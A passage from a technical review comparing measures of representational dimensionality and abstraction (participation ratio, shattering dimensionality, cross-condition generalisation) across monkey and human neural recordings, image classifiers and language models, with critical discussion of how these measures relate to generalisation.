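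Cross-condition generalisation works best when the direction from circles to triangles is the same for red shapes as for blue ones. The parallelism score measures this as the average cosine of the angle between these directions. It is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. If the direction is reversed, accuracy falls below the chance level of 50%. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports an example from people pursuing prey on a screen. A decoder trained to tell whether the person's own position was on the left or right was 73% accurate when applied to the prey they had chosen and 32% accurate when applied to the other prey.

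Shattering dimensionality measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear decoder can learn, whether or not the groupings are meaningful. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. One version is the share of these groupings that a decoder can learn, while Bernardi and colleagues use the decoder's average accuracy over all 35. When shattering dimensionality is high, a neuron that takes a weighted sum of the recorded activity could learn almost any yes/no response to the eight conditions.

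### Eight conditions on a cube

Suppose a network receives strings that either follow a rule or don't, consist of letters or brackets, and are long or short. These three binary variables give eight conditions, and the network represents each one as a single point, without noise.

If the points lie at the corners of a cube, with one variable along each axis, the variance is equal in three directions and PR is 3. A decoder trained to detect the rule in strings of letters also works on strings of brackets, because the rule has the same direction in both. But a linear decoder can separate only 7 of the 35 groupings. Three of them are the variables themselves, and the other four put one corner and its three neighbours on the same side. No linear decoder can separate an exclusive-or (XOR) grouping, such as the strings that either follow the rule or consist of letters, but not both.

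If all eight points are instead the same distance from one another, they spread evenly over seven directions and PR is 7. A decoder can separate any grouping of the points, but it doesn't generalise for any of the variables. A condition left out of training is equally far from all the training conditions, so the decoder performs at chance on it.

A distorted cube combines the advantages of both. The one in the table has the cube's three directions plus four more, each with a quarter of the variance of an original direction.

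| Arrangement of the eight conditions | PR | Separable groupings out of 35 | Variables that generalise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two points, one for each value of the rule | 1 | 1 | The rule |
| Two points, one for each string length | 1 | 1 | Length |
| Cube | 3 | 7 | All three |
| Cube with the conditions shuffled among the corners | 3 | 7 | Usually none |
| Distorted cube | 4.9 | 35 | All three |
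| Equal distances | 7 | 35 | None |

A count of directions such as PR cannot reveal abstraction, because it depends only on where the points are, and abstraction also depends on which condition each point represents. In the first two rows, PR is 1 whether the single direction codes the rule or the length of the string, though in the second case the network no longer codes the rule at all. Shuffling the conditions among the corners of the cube also leaves the spectrum, and therefore PR, unchanged.

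The distorted cube suggests one way compactness and abstraction could go together. Its four extra directions code interactions among the three variables. Increasing their variance raises PR and makes the coding directions less parallel. When all seven directions have equal variance, PR reaches 7 and generalisation falls to chance. So for a fixed set of conditions, a rise in PR that comes from interactions weakens abstraction.

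### High dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), whose measure resembles shattering dimensionality, found that activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex was about as high-dimensional as it could be. Two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and, after a delay, took a memory test. In some blocks of trials they had to recognise the same sequence, and in others look at the two objects in the order they had appeared. With four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

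The researchers recorded 237 neurons and estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible yes/no labellings of the conditions a linear decoder could produce. They measured dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of that number. During the delay after the second object, dimensionality reached the maximum of 24 once they had enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons. It was below 8 for simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task.

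The extra dimensions came from neurons that responded to combinations. One neuron, for example, responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

Across the 12 conditions of the recall task, dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. This analysis used the 121 neurons with enough error trials. A decoder could identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials disappeared when Rigotti and colleagues removed the nonlinear part of the responses, but remained when they removed the linear part instead.

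*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to choose a direction. In the retrosplenial cortex, information about the XOR of the cues was 86% lower on error trials than on correct trials.

Both results are correlational, so a third factor, such as a lapse of attention, might have caused both the error and the loss of mixed responses. Still, they fit the cube example. If the right response depends on a combination of variables, a linear readout needs directions that a perfect cube lacks.

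### Abstract and high-dimensional at once

Bernardi and colleagues measured abstraction and shattering dimensionality in the same neurons. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images the correct action earned a reward, and for the other two it only avoided a delay. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for all four images reversed without warning. Each set of rules is a context, and the two contexts, two actions and two reward values define eight conditions.

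The monkeys appeared to infer the change of context. Their accuracy fell sharply on the first image after a reversal, but it was then above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They first analysed the period just before the neurons could respond to a new image, when activity still carried information about the previous trial. Context and value were abstract in all three areas, and action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex. After the image appeared, it rose to between 0.88 and 0.89.

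Those values are hard to interpret on their own, because the best linear decoders would average 89% accuracy even on a noise-free cube, where only 20% of the groupings are separable. On each grouping they could not separate, they would still get six or seven of the eight conditions right. Bernardi and colleagues therefore simulated noisy boxes, with side lengths chosen to reproduce the measured cross-condition generalisation. In every area, the real shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of the 100 simulations, so the neurons' geometry was more like the distorted cube than the perfect one.

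Ordinary decoding accuracy did not reliably indicate abstraction. After the image appeared, a decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there was at chance.

Abstraction was weaker on error trials. Cross-condition generalisation for context fell by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus, 6.9 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 6.5 in the anterior cingulate cortex, all significant drops. Ordinary decoding of context fell by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points respectively. These drops were not significant, which Bernardi and colleagues present as a contrast, but the estimates were about three times as uncertain. The errors may therefore reflect a weaker context signal in general, not specifically a loss of its abstract format.

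High shattering dimensionality doesn't imply a high PR. Bernardi and colleagues found that a measure based on principal components could be low while shattering dimensionality was high, especially before the image appeared. A direction with little variance adds almost nothing to PR, but a decoder can use it if its signal is reliable. Much of the apparent conflict between "abstraction needs low dimensionality" and "the prefrontal cortex is high-dimensional" comes from using "dimensionality" for both measures. The same activity could have a low PR, allow a decoder to separate nearly every grouping of conditions, and represent a few variables abstractly.

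Artificial networks can also learn to combine abstraction with high dimensionality. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Only those two variables became abstract in the network's last hidden layer, yet the layer's shattering dimensionality was 0.96.

Other recordings fit the proposal by Chakraborty and colleagues better. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same, their prefrontal cortex represented the decision in a low-dimensional subspace, and a decoder for the decision generalised to new pairs of numbers. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the effective dimensionality of cortical activity before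 a movement, and cross-condition generalisation fell. The second result resembles the cube example, in which extra variance goes into directions that differ between conditions.

Abstraction can also develop with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared how neurons coded context in two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, a neuron's preference in one set did not predict its preference in the other (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

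### Predicting the visual cortex

Other studies compare image networks with the brain. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and an animal, fit a linear regression from the network's activations to the neurons' responses, and test it on new pictures. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with higher-dimensional representations tended to predict responses in the visual cortex better, which suggests that low dimensionality is not always an advantage.

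Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, replied that this correlation needed a theoretical explanation and that eigenvalues alone could not supply one. They wrote the prediction error as a sum over the principal directions of the network's activations:

error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ

Wᵢ is the share of the neural response that lies along direction i, and Eᵢ is the fraction of that share that the regression still fails to predict after training on a given number of pictures. Eᵢ depends only on the eigenvalues and is smaller for directions with larger eigenvalues. Two networks with the same eigenvalues, and so the same PR, can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict neural responses if their directions align differently with those responses.

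The formula closely matched the actual errors for 516 stages of 32 networks. To separate the effects of eigenvalues and alignment, Canatar and colleagues combined the eigenvalues from one stage of a network with the alignment from another. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, eigenvalues from an early stage lowered the error, and the source of the alignment made little difference. For inferotemporal cortex, alignment from a late stage lowered the error. They also found that trained networks outperform untrained ones because of better alignment. So Elmoznino and Bonner's correlation may reflect a real benefit of a flatter spectrum in some areas, but the error also depends on alignment.

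More recent work on mice is consistent with the correlation. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared models of mouse V1 with different architectures and found that those with steeper spectra predicted neural activity less well. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), doubling the number of dimensions used to represent descriptions of a film, from 64 to 128, was associated with better predictions of brain activity, including in frontal regions. The second result also calls for caution, because a regression may predict better simply because it has more features.

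None of this measures abstraction, because a network can predict responses to pictures by matching many fine visual details without inferring a rule. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) examined which pictures most strongly activated different directions of human V1 activity, up to the 1,024th, and found no interpretable patterns for the high-numbered directions. A network could become more accurate by matching such directions without getting better at abstraction.

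### The same test in people and language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave a text version of the monkeys' reversal game to 58 people and several language models, including 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each trial, the player sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", chooses left or right, and learns whether the choice earned money. Occasionally, the correct choices for all four words reverse without warning.

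After one mistake, a player who infers the reversal will answer correctly for the other words, unlike one who relearns each word separately. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first opportunity to apply it after each reversal was significantly above chance. The open models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions, less often than people. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the study excluded the 17 participants with an overall accuracy below 80%, leaving 41, while models only had to perform above chance just before the reversals.

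The study recorded no brain activity. Its benchmark was earlier work by Courellis and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons in the human hippocampus represented context abstractly in sessions where people made inferences. Zeng and Wang looked for the same pattern in the open models, leaving out the final layer:

| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
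| Ordinary decoding of context | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| Cross-condition generalisation of context | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism score for context | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Cross-condition generalisation of word identity | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The models represented the words equally well in both kinds of session but represented context differently. Part of this difference may come from a stronger context signal, since ordinary decoding improved almost as much as generalisation. Model size may also contribute, because larger models showed inference more often and tended to have clearer context geometry.

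Two training experiments provide stronger evidence. Fine-tuning the models on other sequences from the game raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. In the second experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make the coding directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, not to predict the next word, and this raised the share to 43.2%. Applying the constraint to the higher layers alone improved accuracy at the first opportunity for inference by 21 percentage points, compared with a non-significant 5 points for the lower layers.

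This is evidence that geometry affects inference, but the constraint uses labels for the hidden context, so the model also learns which trials share a context. A control that supplied the same labels without requiring parallel directions would separate the effect of geometry from that of the labels.

The experiment also does not show that compact activations help. If the coding directions became perfectly parallel, the average activations for the eight conditions would occupy at most three dimensions. The rest of the layer's activity could still vary along any number of directions, and none of the study's three measures counts those directions.

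### How parallel directions develop

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived exact formulas for how such geometry develops during training. They considered two yes/no concepts, such as shape and colour, in a simplified network without nonlinearities. Their abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones.

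The score depends on ν, the variance along the interaction direction (the XOR of shape and colour) divided by the variance along the shape direction:

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

α is 1 when there is no interaction, 0 when the two variances are equal, and negative when the interaction variance is larger. At the end of training, ν in a network with one hidden layer equals √(ν_x ν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio for the inputs and the target outputs. For example, if ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.04, then ν is 0.2 and α is 0.67. If the targets encode only shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and abstraction becomes perfect.

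Depth helps when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the same example, α would reach 0.86 with four hidden layers. Smaller initial weights let α get closer to 1 during training, and it may stay near 1 for a long time before declining to the same final value.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common nonlinearities can only weaken positive abstraction or leave it unchanged. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from one feed-forward block. Abstraction increased for all 18 concepts they tested, each a relation between words in two languages, but linear decoders generalised only about one percentage point better on average. In recordings from macaques, two visual concepts were more abstract in inferotemporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area, which agrees with the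 prediction about depth. The exact formulas rely on strong symmetry assumptions, so these tests support the direction of the effects more than their size.

In this model, training can make the class averages more compact as it makes them more abstract. If shape and colour have equal variance, the PR of the four class averages is (2 + ν)² / (2 + ν²), which falls from 3 to 2 as ν falls from 1 to 0. But the most compact averages are the least abstract, because PR approaches 1 and α approaches −1 as the interaction comes to dominate.

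Variation within classes can raise PR without reducing abstraction. Suppose shape and colour each have a variance of 1 and do not interact, and objects of the same class also vary along 100 other directions, with a variance of 0.1 in each. This extra variation raises the layer's PR from 2 to 48, but the shape directions remain parallel, and a decoder that reads only the shape direction makes no more errors than before.

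## Comparisons across finished models

Other researchers have also asked whether the better of two trained networks has lower-dimensional activations. Most of their samples include more networks than that of Chakraborty and colleagues, who studied eight language models, and most of the networks are image classifiers. Better models have lower dimensionality in some samples and higher dimensionality in others.

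Like the eight-model study, these comparisons can show an association but not its cause, because the networks may differ in size, architecture, training data and training recipe at once. Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

The sign of the association still matters for the proposal. If compact activations tend to help generalisation, better models should usually have more compact activations, unless something else hides the effect.

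### Intrinsic dimension in image classifiers

An early result seemed to link compact activations to better generalisation. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues estimated how many coordinates are needed to describe the activations locally at each layer of trained image classifiers. This number, the intrinsic dimension, rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on test images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues cite this result in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) as evidence that compactness goes with accuracy on familiar classes.

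However, linear estimates such as PCA did not show the pattern. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that networks which generalise turn their data into low-dimensional but not necessarily flat sets. A curved set with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can have a PR of 100, so the result is weak evidence about PR or ER. It also concerns generalisation to new pictures of the training classes, which a network can recognise without any abstract rule.

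### Fifty-two ImageNet classifiers

A much larger comparison used PR and found the opposite sign. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) compared 52 classifiers from 13 architecture families, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracy ranged from 58% to 86%. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each network and computed the PR of the final representation before the classifier, which Yadav calls "effective dimension".

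Models with a higher PR tended to be more accurate. The correlation was +0.50, and it rose to +0.67 after Yadav controlled for the logarithm of the parameter count. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the two correlations were +0.64 and +0.75. Yadav treats these figures as a test of transfer, but they may relate PR on CIFAR-10 images to accuracy on ImageNet. The methods section describes CIFAR-10 as a second source of images for measuring geometry and mentions no new classifier for its ten classes.

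Yadav also found that models which compress more are more accurate. Total compression is the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's PR to the first layer's, and its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is −0.65. Since the last layer's PR rises with accuracy, the ratio can only fall if the first layer's PR rises even faster. The more accurate models therefore tend to have more diffuse activations in both layers, so the finding is not clear evidence that compactness helps. Part of the rise in the first layer's PR may come from that layer's design, which applies small overlapping filters in some architectures and cuts the picture into large patches in others.

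Parameter count is a weak control here because it does not account for most of what makes newer designs more accurate. The four VGG models, an older design, have 133 to 144 million parameters and accuracies of 69% to 74%, while the eight newer EfficientNets have only 5 to 66 million parameters and accuracies of 78% to 84%.

Treating the 52 models as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.48–0.80 for the partial correlation of +0.67. Counting each family as a single observation widens the interval to 0.15–0.90. The association among these models is therefore probably positive, but its strength is uncertain.

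The correlation between PR and accuracy reversed sign when Yadav tested text models. Eight text encoders, which turn a passage into numbers for a classifier, learned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The most accurate, ELECTRA-base, scored 95.3% and had a PR of 1.27. The least accurate, BERT-tiny, scored 83.5% and had a PR of 4.43. Across the eight, the correlation was −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. Across four encoders trained on a three-way task, it was −0.94.

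The number of classes may explain the reversal. Suppose a network maps all inputs of a class to the same point and spaces its K class centres evenly. PR is then K − 1, which is 1 for two classes and 999 for a thousand. Moving closer to this arrangement lowers PR in the sentiment task but raises it on ImageNet from any starting value below 999. Yadav did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the PR of a classifier's last layer partly measures how many classes the network separates.

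Yadav also measured 15 text-generating language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen models, on news articles, but this part of the study has no measure of performance. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between total compression and the last layer's PR, which is the numerator of total compression. The two would tend to correlate even if neither were related to quality.

### Whether the noise experiments show causation

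Yadav describes the relationship between PR and accuracy as causal, based on experiments with three networks trained on CIFAR-10. In some experiments, Yadav added noise to the activations just before the classifier, which raised PR and lowered accuracy. In others, Yadav projected the activations onto their leading principal directions, which lowered PR. The table gives results for ResNet18, which had an accuracy of 86.8% before any change. It shows both values where two of Yadav's tables differ slightly.

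| Change to the activations | PR | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
| Extreme values in 10% of entries | 54.0 | −0.41 |
| Uniform noise, range ±0.5 | 51.7 | −0.43 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 55.9 to 56.1 | −0.47 to −0.49 |
| Half of the entries set to zero | 51.3 | −0.86 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.6 | 228.8 | −1.5 |
| Projection onto 9 directions | 8.1 | −0.05 to −0.15 |
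| Projection onto 8 directions | 7.4 | −2.8 to −3.0 |

These results do not justify the word "causal". Noise spreads the activations over more directions and also hides the information that the classifier needs. It is a common cause of both changes, so a strong negative correlation between them is to be expected as the noise increases. The four kinds of noise that bring PR to between 51 and 56 cost different amounts of accuracy, with the largest loss about twice the smallest. If anything, ResNet18 shows how little PR matters on its own, since a 23-fold increase came with a loss of only 1.5 points. (DenseNet121 lost 75.7 points at the same noise level, and it contributes heavily to the pooled correlation of −0.94.)

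The classifier computes ten weighted sums of 512 activations, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on its output. Noise confined to those directions could raise PR to around 500 without changing any of the classifier's answers.

The projections did not improve accuracy either. Reducing PR left accuracy almost unchanged down to nine directions, below which it fell sharply. Ten evenly spread class centres occupy nine directions, so the ninth direction probably separated classes that the other eight could not.

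Higher PR went with higher accuracy across the ImageNet models, but with lower accuracy in the noise experiments. If the noise experiments did show the causal effect of PR, something else would have to produce the positive correlation among the ImageNet models.

Yadav also tested 11 CIFAR-10 networks from six families, and their accuracy rose with PR, from 84.0% at a PR of 1.9 to 95.3% at 4.2. Three of them, ResNet18, ResNet34 and DenseNet121, had PRs of about 4 and accuracies of 94% to 95%. In the noise experiments, the same three architectures started with PRs of 9 to 10 and accuracies of 86% to 88%. Unless Yadav measured PR at different layers in the two groups, higher PR went with higher accuracy across architectures but with lower accuracy between two trainings of the same architecture.

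### Transfer to new classes

Chou and colleagues removed some of these differences by training the networks themselves. They trained five kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays and optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights). Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on test images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a new linear readout of its activations, to distinguish classes that were absent from CIFAR-10. They used the probe's accuracy to measure out-of-distribution performance.

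They compared several measures, each taken from the CIFAR-10 images alone:

- PR, computed for each class separately and then averaged
- numerical rank, the number of eigenvalues at least a thousandth as large as the largest, also averaged over classes
- a measure of neural collapse, the tendency of all activations for a class to shrink to their mean
- two quantities from manifold capacity theory, the effective dimension D and the utility Ψ

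Utility extends the capacity formula from the theory of class separation to α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is again the radius and Ψ lies between 0 and 1. Ψ approaches 0 as classes shrink to points, because further shrinking then barely makes them easier to separate.

Lower PR, D and Ψ each strongly predicted worse transfer to new classes across architectures. Numerical rank was also a good predictor in most settings, with exceptions such as one VGG network. Neural collapse was less consistent, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak predictor. A lower D raises capacity, which makes known classes easier to separate, but it was associated with worse performance on new classes.

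The association did not hold for every kind of unfamiliar input. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of the original ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and low dimensionality no longer consistently predicted failure. High dimensionality is also not enough for good transfer, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional classes and generalise poorly. The association therefore holds only among networks that have already learned the task well.

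This design controls for the training data and, within each architecture, for size, which is more than most of these comparisons do. But it still compares finished models. Galanti and colleagues found that learning rate and weight decay, among other settings, affect the rank of a network's weights, and these two settings could affect transfer by some other route.

Chou and colleagues looked at 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights, the newer of which always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that whichever version had clearly higher D and Ψ on ImageNet would transfer better to nine other datasets, from flowers to aircraft. In RegNet_Y 1.6GF, for example, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% and lower D from 11.1 to 8.6. Probe accuracy at identifying car models falls from 53.9% to 40.6%.

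The method made predictions for 14 architectures and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of all 180 comparisons and in about a third of those 126. Single measures and pairs of measures, including PR, scored between 62% and 76%. The overall result is less general than it appears because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets. For the three vision transformers, the method was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

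Among these pairs, the version with higher ImageNet accuracy had the lower D in 13 of the 14 architectures with a verdict. So within an architecture, better accuracy on familiar classes usually went with more compact classes, whereas Yadav found that more accurate models had more diffuse activations overall.

Earlier work found a similar pattern across the layers of a single network. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk et al., 2023) trained several image networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes at every layer for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy on these new classes usually peaked partway through the network and then fell, along with the numerical rank of the activations. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun et al., 2024) restates the idea as the hypothesis that, in networks with more parameters than they need, the first layers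 form an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers form a tunnel, which compresses the activations and hinders out-of-distribution performance.

Comparing layers within one network holds its size, data and training recipe fixed, but adds depth as a confounder. Later layers are more compressed and more specialised to the original ten classes. Either property could reduce transfer, and the specialisation might cause the compression.

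### Dispersion and perplexity

For language models, the usual measure of performance is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/20, perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

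In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Li, Li and colleagues found that wider spread among activations goes with lower perplexity. They measured spread by representation dispersion, the average cosine distance between the activations for pairs of texts, usually at the last layer. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

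Dispersion sounds like the opposite of compactness, but it measures total variance, which does not affect PR. Scale N activation vectors to length 1 and let m be their mean. The average cosine distance is then

N(1 − |m|²) / (N − 1)

This is exactly the total variance of the scaled vectors, or the sum of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix (with N − 1 as the divisor). For large N, three examples show how separate the two measures are:

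| Arrangement of unit vectors | Average cosine distance | PR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half at one point, half at the opposite point | 1 | 1 |
| Even spread over 100 directions around the origin | 1 | 100 |
| Even spread over 100 directions around a distant mean, with \|m\|² = 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 |

A model can therefore have highly dispersed activations and a low participation ratio, so Li and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Chakraborty and colleagues' proposal.

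Their main result compares different texts within the same model rather than different models. They sorted 100,000 text segments by a model's perplexity and grouped them into bins. The activations were further apart in the bins that the model predicted well. The same pattern appeared in Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen models and in encyclopaedia, news and medical texts. This leaves open whether a model whose activations are further apart overall is a better model.

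The evidence that does compare models comes from the output token embeddings, the rows of the weight matrix that converts the last layer's activations into scores for each possible token. These embeddings don't depend on any input. For mathematics, Li and colleagues added the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and ordinary words. Ranking nine Qwen models by this sum gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on a mathematics test. However, some of the nine had extra mathematical training, which could have both moved the digits apart and improved the answers. Li and colleagues recommend the method only for screening models within one family.

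They also ran a small training experiment that rewarded a GPT-2 model for keeping its activations apart. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 108.2 with the reward and 111.3 without it at the highest learning rate, and 82.0 and 83.0 at the lowest. The gain was larger when they mixed in Python code and pushed the activations for the two kinds of text apart, with perplexity on the Wikipedia part at 158.8 instead of 171.7 at the highest rate. This is evidence that dispersion itself can help early in training, but perplexities this high mean the models had barely begun to learn. Because the reward acts on total variance, PR could have either risen or fallen.

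### Rank, width and capability in language models

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* relates dimensionality to capability more directly, in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. The study predicted each model's average score on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks from its size and four features of its activations, using a fit to the other 13 models. With features based on the rank of the hidden states, the predictions explained 80% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.796). With features from five other analyses of the activations, they explained between 54% and 68%.

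The four features are the minimum rank across layers, the depth of that minimum, the rise from there to the last layer, and the largest direction's share at the last layer. The result shows that hidden-state rank contains information related to capability, but without the fitted coefficients, it is compatible with capable models being either more compact or more diffuse. Five predictors are also a lot for 13 models. A separate analysis found that the relationship between minimum rank and model size differs between model families.

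That analysis also compared predictions from model size alone with predictions from size plus features of the token-covariance maps. Adding the features raised the rank correlation across the 14 models from 0.81 to 0.94, but size alone predicted the scores more accurately. The geometry may help to order models of similar size, but this sample is too small to show how much it adds.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, studied how PR and ER change when only part of a model becomes wider. They trained LLaMA-style models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters with eight widths for the hidden layer of the feed-forward blocks. The next table covers three of these widths for the 130-million-parameter model.

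| Hidden width | PR | ER | PR / width | ER / width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 14 | 135 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 3,072 | 25 | 582 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 | 0.009 | 0.20 |

ER grew almost in proportion to width, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07 in the three models. PR grew more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60, and much less regularly. For two of the three models, the confidence interval for the PR exponent includes zero. Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, which raise ER but have little effect on PR.

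The choice of measure therefore matters when comparing models of different widths. The widest layer in the table is about twice as compact as the narrowest when measured by PR divided by width, but slightly more diffuse when measured by ER divided by width. Chakraborty and colleagues normalised both measures in this way, but for the last layer's activations rather than those inside a feed-forward block, and the growth may differ between the two.

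Jha and Reagen also found that extremely low PR can accompany poor predictions. When they widened the hidden layer of a 250-million-parameter model with normalisation after each block, training became unstable, nearly all the variance moved into one or two directions, and perplexity rose from 27 to above 1,400. Normalising the weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25.1 and 24.3 at the two larger widths. Unstable training probably caused both the low PR and the poor predictions, and Jha and Reagen state that causality "remains unproven". *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) examines the choice of optimiser, which may also affect how PR and ER grow with width.

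### Where the sign comes from

The table sets these results beside the eight-model study. "Lower" means that better performance went with lower values of the measure.

| Study | Measure | Layer | Task | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Last hidden | Familiar image classes | Lower |
| Yadav, image models | PR, all inputs | Last before classifier | 1,000 familiar classes | Higher |
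| Yadav, text encoders | PR, all inputs | Last before classifier | 2 or 3 familiar classes | Lower |
| Chou and colleagues | PR and D, within classes | Last before classifier | New image classes | Higher |
| Chou and colleagues | PR and D, within classes | Last before classifier | Corrupted familiar images | Not consistent |
| *The Tunnel Effect* | Numerical rank | All layers of one network | New image classes | Higher |
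| Li and colleagues | Average cosine distance | Last | Next token, between texts | Higher |
| *How Language Models Compress and Compare* | Hidden-state rank features | Several | Multiple choice | Not given |
| Jha and Reagen | PR and ER | Inside feed-forward blocks | Next token | Higher where training collapsed, otherwise unclear |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | PR and ER, all tokens, normalised | Last | Symbol patterns | Lower |

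The task explains part of the disagreement. Among the networks that Chou and colleagues trained, those with more compact classes tended to transfer worse to new classes, but they did not consistently do worse on corrupted images of familiar ones. The few-shot theory also predicts an advantage for diffuse classes, but that advantage almost vanishes with 100 examples per class, and the probes usually had more than that. A likelier reason for the poor transfer is that the compressed networks had discarded features that the new classes needed but their original ten classes didn't.

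Familiarity with the classes can't be the whole explanation, because Yadav found both positive and negative correlations on familiar classes. Yadav computed PR over all inputs together, and this pooled PR can rise as each class becomes more compact. That effect would reconcile Yadav's positive correlation on ImageNet with the lower D of the more accurate weights in PyTorch. Computing pooled and per-class PR for the same 52 models would test this explanation.

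The direction of the association also depends on the measure. Accuracy on familiar image classes was negatively associated with intrinsic dimension but positively associated with pooled PR. Both results could hold if the activations lie on a curved surface, which can have few intrinsic dimensions yet spread across many linear directions. Dispersion measures total variance, and the table includes it mainly because readers might compare it with the dimension measures because of its name.

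The language-model results are hard to reconcile with the argument from class counts. A model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens is more like a 1,000-class image classifier than a two-class sentiment model, so the argument would predict that better models have a higher PR at the last layer. Chakraborty and colleagues found that better models had a lower one. The results on letter strings may depend on something other than how well a model predicts English, or the correlation may reflect how the Qwen models were trained.

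None of the other studies in the table tested abstraction, because none used inputs on which a rule and the surface form give different answers. The closest test of the out-of-distribution performance described in the proposal was transfer to new image classes, where the more compact networks did worse. But in that test a linear probe learns the new classes from labelled examples, whereas the proposal is about a model that must infer a rule and apply it to new symbols without further training.

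## Comparisons across layers and inputs within language models

Comparing layers, or inputs at the same layer, within a single language model keeps size, architecture and training fixed, which removes the main weakness of comparing different trained models. Researchers can also test abstraction more closely by scrambling a text's meaning while keeping its words, or by changing the words while keeping the rule behind them. But layers differ in depth as well as dimensionality, and most of this work measures intrinsic dimension instead of PR or ER.

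### Sentences with a known number of free choices

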